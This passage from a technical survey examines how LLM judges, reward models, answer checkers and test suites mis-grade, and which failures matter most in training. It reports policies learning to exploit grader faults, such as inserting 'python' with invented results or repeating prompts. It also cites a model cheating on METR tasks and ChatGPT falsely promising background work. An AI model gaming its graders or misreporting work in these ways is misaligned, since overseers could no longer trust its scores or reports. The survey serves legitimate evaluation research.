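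|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| InternLM3-8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% |

The rise averaged 6.9 percentage points. It was largest on mathematics questions, at 11.1 points, although the judges had initially made the fewest mistakes there.

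In the Qwen2.5 family, the number of biases falls from 48 to 27 to 19 as the models get larger. Lai and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger judges are less affected by bias. But the average rise in errors is 4.5 points for the smallest model and 10.1 for the largest. The smallest model's error rate was also close to the 50% expected from guessing before anyone rewrote an answer. A judge that makes more mistakes gives the teacher more cases to explain, so a long list of biases may partly reflect a weak judge.

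### Any rise is too easy a test

BiasScope accepts a candidate bias if the error rate rises at all. A bias with no real effect would join the list nearly half the time, because random changes in verdicts are about as likely to raise the error rate as to lower it. The algorithm also keeps no record of rejected candidates, so a useless one can return in the next round under a slightly different description. With four independent attempts, it would have about a 94% chance of being accepted at least once.

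Of the 14 biases that passed the loose test for Qwen3-8B, probably only a couple are false entries. The judge's error rate on the original pairs varied between 36.6% and 37.1% from round to round, although the pairs hadn't changed. "Moral licensing", a term from psychology for letting a good deed excuse a bad one, passed with an error rate of 37.1% when that round's baseline was 36.7%. That is two or three extra mistakes in 620, and no more than the judge made on the original pairs in later rounds. "Stereotype bias" passed with a rise of 0.8 points. The other 12 biases raised the error rate by at least 3.8 points, and "elaboration bias" added about 63 mistakes, far too many to be chance. A significance test of the kind used for paired edits, corrected for the number of candidates, would have separated the two groups.

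Even a large rise in the error rate doesn't prove that the teacher named the right cause. The rewritten answers were longer, and judges tend to favour length. On RewardBench, rewriting increased Llama's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but the rate fell to 27.9% when Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers to about their original length. The cut may have hidden some of the effect of the other biases, since an answer that stops in mid-sentence looks worse. Answers that the teacher had only lengthened, cut in the same way, are a better baseline, and their error rate was 24.6%. That leaves about 3 points attributable to the other biases for Llama, and the same calculation gives about 6 for Mistral.

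Rewriting can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. A separate model classified the supposedly wrong answer as matching the correct one in 6.6% of original pairs and 8.5% of rewritten ones. This 1.9-point difference is too small to explain a rise of 10 points, but it could explain all of a rise below 1 point.

The names on the lists also overlap. Qwen3-8B's 14 biases include "length bias", which was on the starting list, and both "educational value bias" and "educational bias". The biases accepted for Qwen2.5-1.5B include a preference for complex explanations and a preference for simple ones. A judge might prefer complex explanations for some kinds of question and simple ones for others, but neither entry specifies when the preference applies. Two people sorting the judge's mistakes could easily put the same case under different names, so many of these biases need more work before they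 can count as failure modes.

### Stricter searches of reward models

Reward models need this kind of search as much as LLM judges do. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong reward models and found that length, sycophancy and overconfidence still distorted their scores despite years of work on those biases. They also found new problems involving answer order and the styles of particular models.

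Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use a search similar to BiasScope's with a much harder final test. A language model reads several responses to the same prompt, together with their rewards, and suggests features that the high-scoring ones share. Another model then rewrites responses to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. For a feature A, this gives two measurements:

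- R(A) is the average reward with the feature minus the average reward without it.
- J(A) is the share of pairs in which a trusted judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature, with a tie counting as half.

A feature counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning the reward model favors it and the judge doesn't. The program keeps the most promising features, generates variations on them and tests those too.

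Each surviving feature must finally pass a test on prompts the search hasn't used, with rewrites by models from three companies and a correction for the number of candidates. Using three rewriters reduces the risk that one model's habits cause the effect. The researchers ran this on Skywork-V2-8B, which led a major reward-model benchmark at the time, using prompts on 20 topics. After they removed duplicates and features that people might not mind, 17 candidates from 7 topics were left. On a third set of prompts, 10 of these held up for both the reward model and the judge. The other seven failed even though they had passed a corrected test, which suggests how many of BiasScope's entries might fail if retested on new data.

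The oddest discovery was that the reward model often scores a response higher when it has three spaces between words. No published list would have led anyone to test this, and the search found it only because one sampled response contained a typo, which led the language model to propose spelling mistakes first. Those lowered the reward, and repeated words lowered it even more, but the next variation, extra spaces, raised it.

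More worryingly, the search found that when users asked about events that had never happened, the model favoured responses with an unsourced quotation from an official. The search had found only this special case, but the researchers suspected a broader problem and tested invented details in general. These raised the reward by an average of 2.52, although the judge preferred the invented version in only 15.6% of pairs.

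*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) tests each proposed cause in both directions. The method takes two responses to the same prompt and asks a model why the reward model prefers one of them. If the suggested cause is friendly wording, for example, a rewriter adds friendly wording to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls. Testing both directions guards against rewrites that raise or lower every score, since these would fail in one direction.

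He and colleagues use the results to train a model that gives better explanations. For a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, 43% to 45% of the trained models' explanations passed in both directions, compared with 38% for GPT-4o and 19% for a method restricted to a fixed list of features. More than half the explanations from the best version still failed, so each one needs testing before it is added to a list.

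From 50 pairs of responses scored by RM-Mistral-7B, and after filtering and grouping, the team arrived at six candidate mechanisms:

- padding an answer with words that add nothing
- using polished or technical language
- repeating details from the user's question
- adding related topics that the user didn't ask about
- using more decisive wording
- adding precise statements of uncertainty

JudgeBiasBench already covered padding and decisive wording, under the names length and assertiveness. Precise uncertainty is less familiar, but the published example of it is flawed. The original answer tells the user to expect about 70% accuracy, and the rewrite adds "roughly 80–90% confidence", a figure with no basis in the question. A reward model that scores the rewrite higher might be rewarding expressions of uncertainty, or it might be failing to detect an invented number. These would be separate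 entries in a list and would need different fixes.

To test whether the six mechanisms were useful, He and colleagues added them to rejected responses and trained the reward model on the results. Its accuracy on JudgeBiasBench rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, while training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to only 70.1%. On a second benchmark, training on ordinary data alone produced most of the gain.

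### From small judges to large ones

If the biases of small models also affect large ones, a team can search for them in a small model and apply the results to the larger grader it uses. Lai and colleagues tested this by building JudgeBench-Pro, a harder version of JudgeBench. They applied ten biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B to the wrong answer in each of the 620 pairs, producing 6,200 new pairs. They kept the 1,341 that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, got wrong regardless of which answer came first. Four people then checked these and removed 163 in which the two answers were equivalent, leaving 1,178.

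| Judge | Errors on JudgeBench | Errors on JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

Error rates rose by an average of 25.9 points, and three of the five judges did worse than chance. The biases probably contributed, since the annotators checked that bias had caused Qwen3-32B's mistakes. But we can't tell from the table how much they contributed, because the benchmark contains only pairs that a strong model had already misjudged twice. Some of those questions would be difficult for any judge even without the rewriting. Testing the same five judges on the original versions of the 1,178 pairs would separate the effect of the biases from the effect of choosing hard questions.

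For the same reason, GPT-4o's 74.7% doesn't measure how often it goes wrong in ordinary use. The benchmark includes only the rewritten pairs that Qwen3-32B failed on, which were about 22% of the total.

### What a language model can't propose

A language model can suggest a failure only if it can detect the feature involved and describe it. With their usual teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, Lai and colleagues accepted 29 biases for the Llama judge. The number fell to 19 when they used GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher, and to 9 with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. The judge was the same each time, so the length of the list depended heavily on the teacher.

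Teacher models also tend to use familiar names for biases. BiasScope asks its teacher to identify biases, and the answers include several from introductory psychology, such as confirmation bias and hindsight bias. One list for Mistral includes speciesism, based on a case in which the judge's response questioned whether a pufferfish was fit for public office. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy avoid this by asking the model only for features that appear more often in high-scoring responses, without telling it what the search is for.

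A search can also discard a failure because it matches one on the starting list. In one experiment, Lai and colleagues started BiasScope with five social biases, including gender and racial stereotypes, instead of its usual seven biases. After one round on three judges, almost all the biases it returned were about things such as length and complexity. They take this as some evidence that social biases hardly affect the judges. But BiasScope deletes candidates that match the starting list, so if a judge did favour gender stereotypes, it would probably have left that bias out of its results.

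The search of Skywork-V2-8B had a different blind spot. To measure it, the search's designers planted biases in a reward model and checked whether the first step proposed them. The biases involved features that a program can recognise, such as opening with "Sure" or using a bulleted list. The language model often found a planted bias even when random noise added to the scores nearly hid it, but it did much worse when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled responses had the feature. A reward model might strongly prefer answers in verse, for example, but the first step won't propose that bias if none of the samples is in verse. Later variations might still reach it, as they did with the triple spaces.

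Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, look for patterns first and try to describe them afterwards. They had three judges, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, choose between the responses in 27,734 pairs. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trained a small neural network to break the difference between the two responses in a pair into a few of 32 recurring features. A language model then looked at the five strongest examples of each feature and wrote a description. A second model tested each description on 100 other pairs, and 18 of the 32 features passed.

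The 18 include some differences nobody would be likely to guess. For example, all three judges leaned towards answers about concrete structures and measurable processes, whereas people leaned towards flexibility and accepting uncertainty. However, the method shows only what correlates with a verdict. Finding out whether concreteness itself sways the judges would require editing answers, as in a paired test.

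A difference from human preferences isn't necessarily a failure either. Many lawyers would agree with GPT-5.1 on legal questions from Reddit, where it favored advice about facts and formal procedures more than the site's users did, and favored advice to sue or install surveillance equipment less.

The study also suggests that a list written in words could miss a good deal of what decides a judge's verdict. Wedgwood and colleagues measured how well each set of features predicted the verdicts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The set with 18 describable features scored between 0.61 and 0.66. Features taken from a network trained to predict the verdicts scored between 0.81 and 0.84, but at most 6 of those 32 had a reliable description. Some of the others may reflect sound judgment, and a person might be able to describe features that the language model couldn't.

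A repair that relies on a fixed list has the same limit. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a reward model for each new dataset, based on which features most affect its scores there. This improved accuracy on three bias benchmarks by 6.9 to 18.0 points on average. But the method can correct only for features its designers defined in advance, such as length and confidence, so it would not correct for triple spaces.

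### Fuzzing answer checkers and test suites

Searching an answer checker or a test suite for failures is much faster, because a program can write the outputs and each verdict takes a fraction of a second. Software engineers call this fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of strange inputs to see which ones break it. But a faulty grader usually returns a normal-looking wrong verdict instead of crashing, so the tester needs something to compare the verdict with.

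*Before the Model Learns the Bug* compares a lenient checker with a strict one. If the lenient checker accepts an output and the strict one rejects it, at least one of them is wrong, and a person can check which. The comparison narrows the review to a small number of suspicious outputs.

The study covers answers to arithmetic problems, short Python functions, and tool calls, which are structured messages that a model sends to another program, for example to schedule a meeting. A generator alters these outputs in set ways, such as adding a contradictory answer or changing the name of the tool, and labels each result correct or incorrect based on how it produced it. The lenient checkers contain deliberate bugs like those programmers make in practice. The arithmetic checker accepts the first matching number anywhere in the response, and the Python checker accepts a program that merely prints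 the expected result.

Over ten runs, the lenient checkers accepted 83.2% of incorrect arithmetic answers, 86.9% of incorrect tool calls and 55.7% of incorrect programs, while the strict checkers accepted none. The percentages mean little on their own, since the same person chose the bugs and the test cases. The strict checkers' perfect score on tool calls and programs is also weak evidence, because those sets contained no correct outputs and a checker that rejected everything would have scored the same.

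The study's method of tracing each fault is more useful, because it would show a developer with time for only one repair which to choose. It adds one check at a time to the lenient checker and repeats the test. In arithmetic, the checker at first accepted 100 of 120 incorrect answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 28, looking for contradictory answers made no further difference, and a tighter numerical tolerance cut it to 0.

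The disagreements can also guide the search. In a second round, the program made new variations of the outputs on which the checkers had disagreed. The share of arithmetic outputs that only the lenient checker accepted then rose from 51.3% to 100%. It rose because the search was better targeted, not because the checker got worse. A policy in training gets similar feedback. In another experiment, a simple search was given only the buggy arithmetic checker's verdicts. In 94 of 100 trials, it took at most two attempts to find an incorrect answer that the checker would accept.

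In a trial of the method on existing software, Math-Verify, the checking library that Xin audited, accepted 10 of 60 incorrect answers. All 10 contained the right number but didn't mark it as the final answer, so accepting them is a mistake only if the task requires a marked answer. Another tool, jsonschema, which checks the format of structured messages, accepted none of 80 incorrect tool calls. But it couldn't read any of them, so it never checked their contents. A result of zero false acceptances is easy to misread, so the report needs to include how many outputs the grader could process.

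According to the study, a finding of zero errors covers only the generated cases. This limit matters because the generator works from fixed templates, and real policies produce outputs that no template contains. If a failure occurred in one of every 1,000 generated outputs, a run of 500 would miss it about 60% of the time. A longer run would make a miss less likely, but only for failures that the templates can produce.

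### Using a signal that doesn't come from the grader

All these searches need a reference, such as a benchmark's answer key, a trusted judge or a stricter checker, so like Scale AI's panel they miss any mistake the reference shares with the grader. One way to avoid this is to look at what happens after the verdict.

OpenAI has tried this with ChatGPT. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using language models to search past conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for those in which the user became more upset or frustrated. The models then considered whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause this, and grouped the problems they found. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

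This method finds failures of assistants, not graders, but it shows what an independent signal can add. In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and the assistant wrote code that deleted entire rows. A grader reading the code might well have passed it, since it did one of the things the user could have meant. The problem was discovered only because the user ran the code, lost data and complained. In another case, the assistant kept promising to work in the background and deliver a result later, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours.

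A team could look for similar signals about its grader. If customers keep returning code that a test suite passed, the suite probably has false acceptances. If people get a blocked request accepted by rewording it slightly, the safety classifier may have false rejections. Neither signal requires another model to evaluate the grader's verdict.

However, the signal is independent only at the first step. At OpenAI, a language model decided whether the user was upset and whether the assistant was to blame. When Sheahan compared models with human experts, older models did this noticeably worse than newer ones. Users' reactions also don't reveal failures that users like. Someone who gets a flattering but false answer may leave happy, so this is a poor way to find sycophancy. And the signal comes only after the failure has affected someone, whereas a team can fuzz a checker before using it.

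### When to stop searching

The searches differ most in what they can reach and in what brings them to an end.

| Search | What it needs | What it can find | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiasScope | Pairs with a known better answer, and a strong teacher | Biases that the teacher can name from the judge's mistakes | When a round adds nothing, or after four rounds |
| Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy | Prompts, reward scores and a trusted judge | Features that the reward model likes and the judge dislikes | After a set number of rounds |
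| RewardExplainer | Reward scores and a model trained to explain them | Differences between two responses that a rewriter can add and remove | After a chosen sample, here 50 pairs |
| Wedgwood and colleagues | Thousands of pairs judged by models and people | Recurring patterns, including some that have no description | After 32 features |
| Fuzzing | A generator and a stricter checker | Disagreements on outputs that the generator can produce | After a set number of cases |
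| User reactions | Real conversations and permission to read them | Failures that upset users | No natural end |

Most of these searches stop when they use up a preset budget. That is fine if the team records the budget next to the results, so that readers don't mistake a short search for a thorough one.

BiasScope's rule looks more informative, but an empty round shows only that one teacher found no new biases in one judge on one set of pairs. For Qwen3-8B, the four rounds added 9, 4, 1 and 0 biases, and Lai and colleagues suggest that a pattern like this means the search is gradually exhausting the biases it can discover. But every round used the same teacher and the same pairs. In single-round searches on a different dataset of about 9,000 pairs, they found 12 biases for Mistral using a quarter of the data and 27 using all of it. The numbers also grew for the other two judges they tried.

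The acceptance test also affects when the search stops. With a loose test, useless candidates keep getting added to the list by chance, so the search runs too long. A strict test lets through fewer false entries but may produce an empty round while real, weaker biases remain.

Before a team stops searching, it makes sense to change the part of the search most likely to limit it and then search again. The team might use a teacher from another company, prompts on new topics, or a generator with different templates. If the second search finds several new failures, the first ended too early. The team can also plant a few known faults in a copy of the grader, as in the test on reward models. If the search misses them, the team can't conclude that no failures are left. Finding them all is weaker evidence, because someone had to think of each fault before planting it.

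## Deciding which listed failures matter most

Tests and searches can confirm dozens of failures when a team has time to fix only a few. A rare failure can do far more damage than a common one, so ranking them by frequency alone can mislead. Egashira and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on arithmetic with deliberately faulty graders. With a correct grader, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. With one that accepted a random half of all wrong answers, it still reached 82.2%. But when the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model ended at 0.6%. A larger model, OLMo3-7B, also collapsed with the "python" grader, although that grader accepted very few wrong answers when training began.

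### Four questions to ask about each failure

1. How often does the triggering condition occur in the outputs that the grader will judge?
2. How bad is the wrong verdict? Passing an answer that leaves out a drug's maximum dose is worse than rejecting a good answer because of its layout.
3. Can the policy produce the condition? If it can, and the grader rewards it, training may turn a rare error into a constant one.
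4. Would another check catch the error before it affects training, a published score or a user?

The third question matters most in training. Safety classifiers have a similar problem, because people look for wording that gets past them. When nobody trains on a benchmark's verdicts, frequency and severity usually matter more.

The table applies the questions to three failures of the invented medical grader. The frequencies are also invented.

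| Failure | Initial frequency | Effect | Can the policy produce it? | Other check | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts "follow the dose on the packet" as a maximum dose | 1% of answers | Patients don't learn the limit | Yes, and it earns reward | None | High |
| Rejects limits given in tablets | 12% of answers | The policy loses reward for good answers | Yes, but it learns to avoid it | Clinicians review rejected answers | Medium |
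| Attaches scores to the wrong answers after a time-out | 3% of answers | Rewards become partly random | No | A program compares answer numbers | Low |

Ranking by frequency would put the packet failure last.

### Random errors and J

A policy cannot learn to produce random errors, so their effect depends mainly on how often they occur. Youden's index, J, combines the two error rates:

J = 1 − (false-acceptance rate + false-rejection rate)

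A grader that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones has J = 1 − (0.10 + 0.20) = 0.70. If accepted answers get a reward of 1 and rejected ones get 0, the average reward is 0.80 for correct answers and 0.10 for wrong ones, and J is the difference. This difference matters because GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares each response with others to the same question, so only differences in reward affect what the policy learns.

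Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens under GRPO when errors are random:

- If J is positive, correct answers earn more on average and wrong answers become rarer.
- If J is zero, correct and wrong answers earn the same, and the policy has nothing to learn from. A grader that accepts everything has a J of zero, as does one that flips a coin.
- If J is negative, wrong answers earn more and training makes the policy worse.

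In the simplest version of their model, the share of wrong responses to a question, p, changes at the rate

−η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For the grader with J = 0.70 and a policy that is right half the time, this gives about 70% of the speed of learning with a perfect grader. The formula also gives zero when p is 1, so a policy that never answers a question correctly can't learn to, however good the grader is.

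To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and flipped the test suite's verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of validation problems before training.

| J | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
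| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicted the direction in every row. But the two graders with J = 0.3 gave different results, and false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. A possible explanation from the formula is that when the policy is mostly wrong, a grader that only makes false rejections gives few rewards, so σ is small and each update is larger. On a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, learning with this grader is about 2.3 times as fast as with the grader that only makes false acceptances. The order reverses once the policy solves the problem more than half the time.

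According to the theory, any grader with a positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one, only more slowly. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it ended after 1,410 steps with clear gaps remaining. Many teams also penalise the policy for moving too far from its starting point, and under the theory, final accuracy then depends on J.

Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that reversed the rewards on a share of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions reversed (J = 0.2), compared with 75.85% with none reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

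J describes a whole grader, so it can help a team choose between graders but can't rank individual failures. Of the two MATH-500 graders compared earlier, the rule-based checker has a J of about 0.90 and the language model has a J of about 0.50. Both are well above zero, but the language model's false acceptances may have triggers that a policy can learn.

### Errors that a policy can trigger

Egashira and colleagues used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can always grade correctly. They then added one kind of error at a time to the grader and trained two models for 500 steps.

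| Grader's error | Final accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Final accuracy, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

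False rejections did little lasting harm because the policy could learn to avoid the rejected format. Even when the grader rejected every answer in English, learning started late but still took place. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo got past the language detector by repeating English words. But if a grader rejects all answers in one subject, the policy can't avoid the rejections and gets no useful signal there.

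In the "Certainly" case, the policy began its responses with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Accuracy improved at first, but soon nearly every response earned the full reward. GRPO and similar algorithms learn from differences in reward between responses, so they had little left to learn from and accuracy plateaued.

Responses with the word "python" contained Python-like code that nobody ran, followed by an invented result. The grader rewarded these responses, so the policy stopped using the step-by-step arithmetic that had produced correct answers.

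### The trigger's advantage and initial frequency

To explain why some triggers cause a plateau and others a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured each trigger's conditional advantage. This shows whether responses containing the trigger are better or worse than the policy's other responses to the same questions, judged by true correctness:

C(t) = the average of (r* − μ) / s over all responses that contain trigger t

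r* is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of r* across the responses to that question. Suppose one of four responses is correct. The correct response scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. A trigger that appears only in two of the wrong responses has an advantage of −0.58, while a trigger that appears in the correct response and one wrong response has an advantage of +0.58.

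They then ran about 60 training runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's responses before training. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase in correct working |
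| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase in correct working |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To answer correctly without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the prompt instead of answering |

"Let me verify" and "reason step by" had almost the same advantage, but only the more frequent phrase ruined the training run. A common trigger earns reward often enough to spread before the policy learns the task. A rare trigger tends to fade as the policy improves if it appears mostly in wrong answers, but if it appears mostly in correct answers, it can spread with them and lead to a plateau.

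Both phrases with a positive advantage also lowered accuracy, so Gupta and Joshi's summary that the drop in accuracy follows the advantage multiplied by the initial frequency is too simple.

How reliably the trigger works matters too. When the grader accepted wrong answers with "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the trigger and learned almost normally. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but that measure depends on true correctness, so changing how often the grader accepts the trigger doesn't directly change it. A likelier explanation is that wrong answers with "python" now earned only half the full reward on average, while correct answers always earned all of it.

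A team can estimate the advantage and frequency before training by sampling the starting policy and getting reference judgments. The estimates apply only to that policy. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the same fault did not harm it.

A grader that accepts fewer wrong answers doesn't always improve training. When the arithmetic grader accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than when it accepted them on both sides. But training went worse with the one-sided grader, especially for OLMo, probably because the rewards pushed the policy towards consistently high or low answers.

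### A leaky test suite that did little damage

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examines errors in a real test suite. Its author preregistered the main comparison and the threshold for a meaningful loss, which means fixing them before the experiment. The policy, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, trained on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. The reward came from the original tests, about three per task, in one set of runs and from about 105 additional tests per task in the other. The additional tests caught many wrong programs that the original tests passed.

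After 400 steps, the policy trained on the original tests had received 8.37 points more training reward but was only 0.20 points less accurate on tasks outside its training set. The upper bound on that accuracy gap was 0.75 points, half the preregistered threshold of 1.5. This is reassuring for this setting, though the whole improvement from training was only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a loss of 0.75 would have been a sizeable part of it.

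The share of false acceptances also hardly grew during training, from 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. On closer inspection, about half of these programs were actually wrong, while many of the others had failed because the additional tests were faulty.

The untrained models already wrote programs with the same mistakes, so training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching new ones. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. When a correct program and a wrong one both passed, they earned the same reward, so the reward didn't favour the wrong one. An 800-step follow-up with two other models found no growth either, although it could easily have missed a modest rise in one of them.

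### Errors that recur across questions

The word "python" worked on every question, whereas a gap in a test suite usually helps only with a particular wrong program on one task. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested whether this difference matters by training a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplications. The grader always accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each question, and the researchers varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer.

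Before training, an average of 12.8% of the answers the grader accepted for each question were wrong. After training, this share fell to 2.5% and true accuracy reached 97.4% when the grader accepted a different wrong answer for each question. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 questions, the share rose to 16.0% and true accuracy reached only 84.0%.

This happens because a model learns from many questions at once. Rewarding a wrong answer on one question makes the model more likely to give it on others, and rejecting it makes the model less likely to. When Li and colleagues gave each question separate parameters, the pattern disappeared.

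The rise from 12.8% to 16.0% is not reliable on its own, because the ten runs ended between 2% and 56%, with a median of 11%. The increase with sharing is better supported, since it appeared at every learning rate where training was stable. Li and colleagues suggest that this increase may explain why earlier studies disagree, but an experiment on multiplication can't show whether that is true for large models.

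Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart, which is the most useful result for ranking failures. A repair is therefore likely to help more if it targets wrong answers that the policy already gives to many questions.

When errors come from particular tasks, a team can rank the tasks instead. The MBPP study sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. This predicted where false acceptances would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of the false acceptances.

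### Whether another check would catch the error

A severe failure can rank lower if a simple check stops it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, five of ten mathematics runs collapsed because an LLM judge accepted wrong responses, 88% of which were empty. A program that rejects empty responses would have caught most of them.

The check has to cover the kind of error you need to catch. TinyV, a small model that re-examines only the answers a rule-based checker rejects, improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to training time, but it can't catch wrong answers that the checker accepts. A second judge may also make the same mistakes as the first. In another study in the survey, nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

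Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the faulty grader with a correct one at regular intervals. When they did this once every 10 steps, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Stopping the collapse caused by "python" required the correct grader every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct answers.

### Rankings go out of date

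The ranking can change even if nobody alters the grader. In the earlier example, from *Variation in Verification* by Yefan Zhou and colleagues (cited by Gupta and Joshi), a grader's rate of correctly rejecting wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the models it graded became stronger. If it also rejected 10% of correct answers throughout (an invented figure), J would fall from 1 − (0.32 + 0.10) = 0.58 to 1 − (0.83 + 0.10) = 0.07, leaving almost no useful signal.

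That study compared different models rather than following one policy through training, so it doesn't show how fast a ranking goes out of date. But the exploitation rate Scale AI reported rose during training under the weak grader.

How much a failure matters also depends on the difficulty of the questions. In the same study, graders rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. If a team moves its policy on to harder questions, a minor entry about false rejections could become a major one.

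Stronger judges may not solve the problem if stronger models also make mistakes that are harder to spot. In an exploratory part of the MBPP study, two large models tried to distinguish correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the original tests. They scored 0.894 and 0.786 on programs written by the small policy, where 0.5 is guessing. They scored between 0.592 and 0.639 on programs written by either of the two large models. This evidence is limited because it covers two judges and one benchmark, and the sets of programs differed in other ways.

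The team should record the policy version and the set of questions that each ranking is based on. When either changes, they should first recheck the failures that the policy can trigger.

### The effect of one kind of error on a headline figure

Recalculating a published score with one kind of error removed helps show how much that error matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a project that gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests. Models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9%, because the original tests had accepted many faulty programs.

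The way a benchmark scores cheating can matter even more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Anyone comparing the model's time horizon with another's needs to know which scoring rule was used for each.

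## Judging how complete the list is

A ranking covers only the failures a team has already found, so the team needs some idea of how many it has missed. People who call a list complete may mean any of three things.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure seen so far fits a category | Coders sort a fresh sample of failures and report how many fit nowhere | Whether other kinds of failure exist |
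| Few kinds of failure remain unseen | Counts of each kind in a random sample, or the overlap between independent lists | Whether the mix of outputs will change |
| Future inputs will rarely cause an unlisted failure | Repeated checks on the outputs that the grader currently receives | Whatever arrives after the last check |

A team can make every failure fit its list by writing categories as broad as "wrong verdict". Only 5 of 329 errors fell under "other or unclear" in Microsoft's codebook, but its category for educational framing was very broad. A good fit is evidence that a list is complete only if the team set the categories before drawing the sample and two coders agree on which category each case belongs in.

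The other two claims concern what ISO 21448 calls the unknown hazardous area. A team can estimate some things about that area from the failures it has found.

### The chance that the next failure is of a new kind

Suppose a team draws 200 of its grader's wrong verdicts at random and sorts them into 24 kinds. Eight of the kinds appear once and four appear twice. The Good–Turing estimator divides the number of kinds seen exactly once (f₁) by the sample size (n):

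chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n = 8 / 200 = 4%

This works because a failure in the sample would have been new to someone who had seen the other 199 only if it was the sole example of its kind. That is true of 8 of the 200. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) traces the formula to a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good and the idea to Alan Turing, whose own justification is lost.

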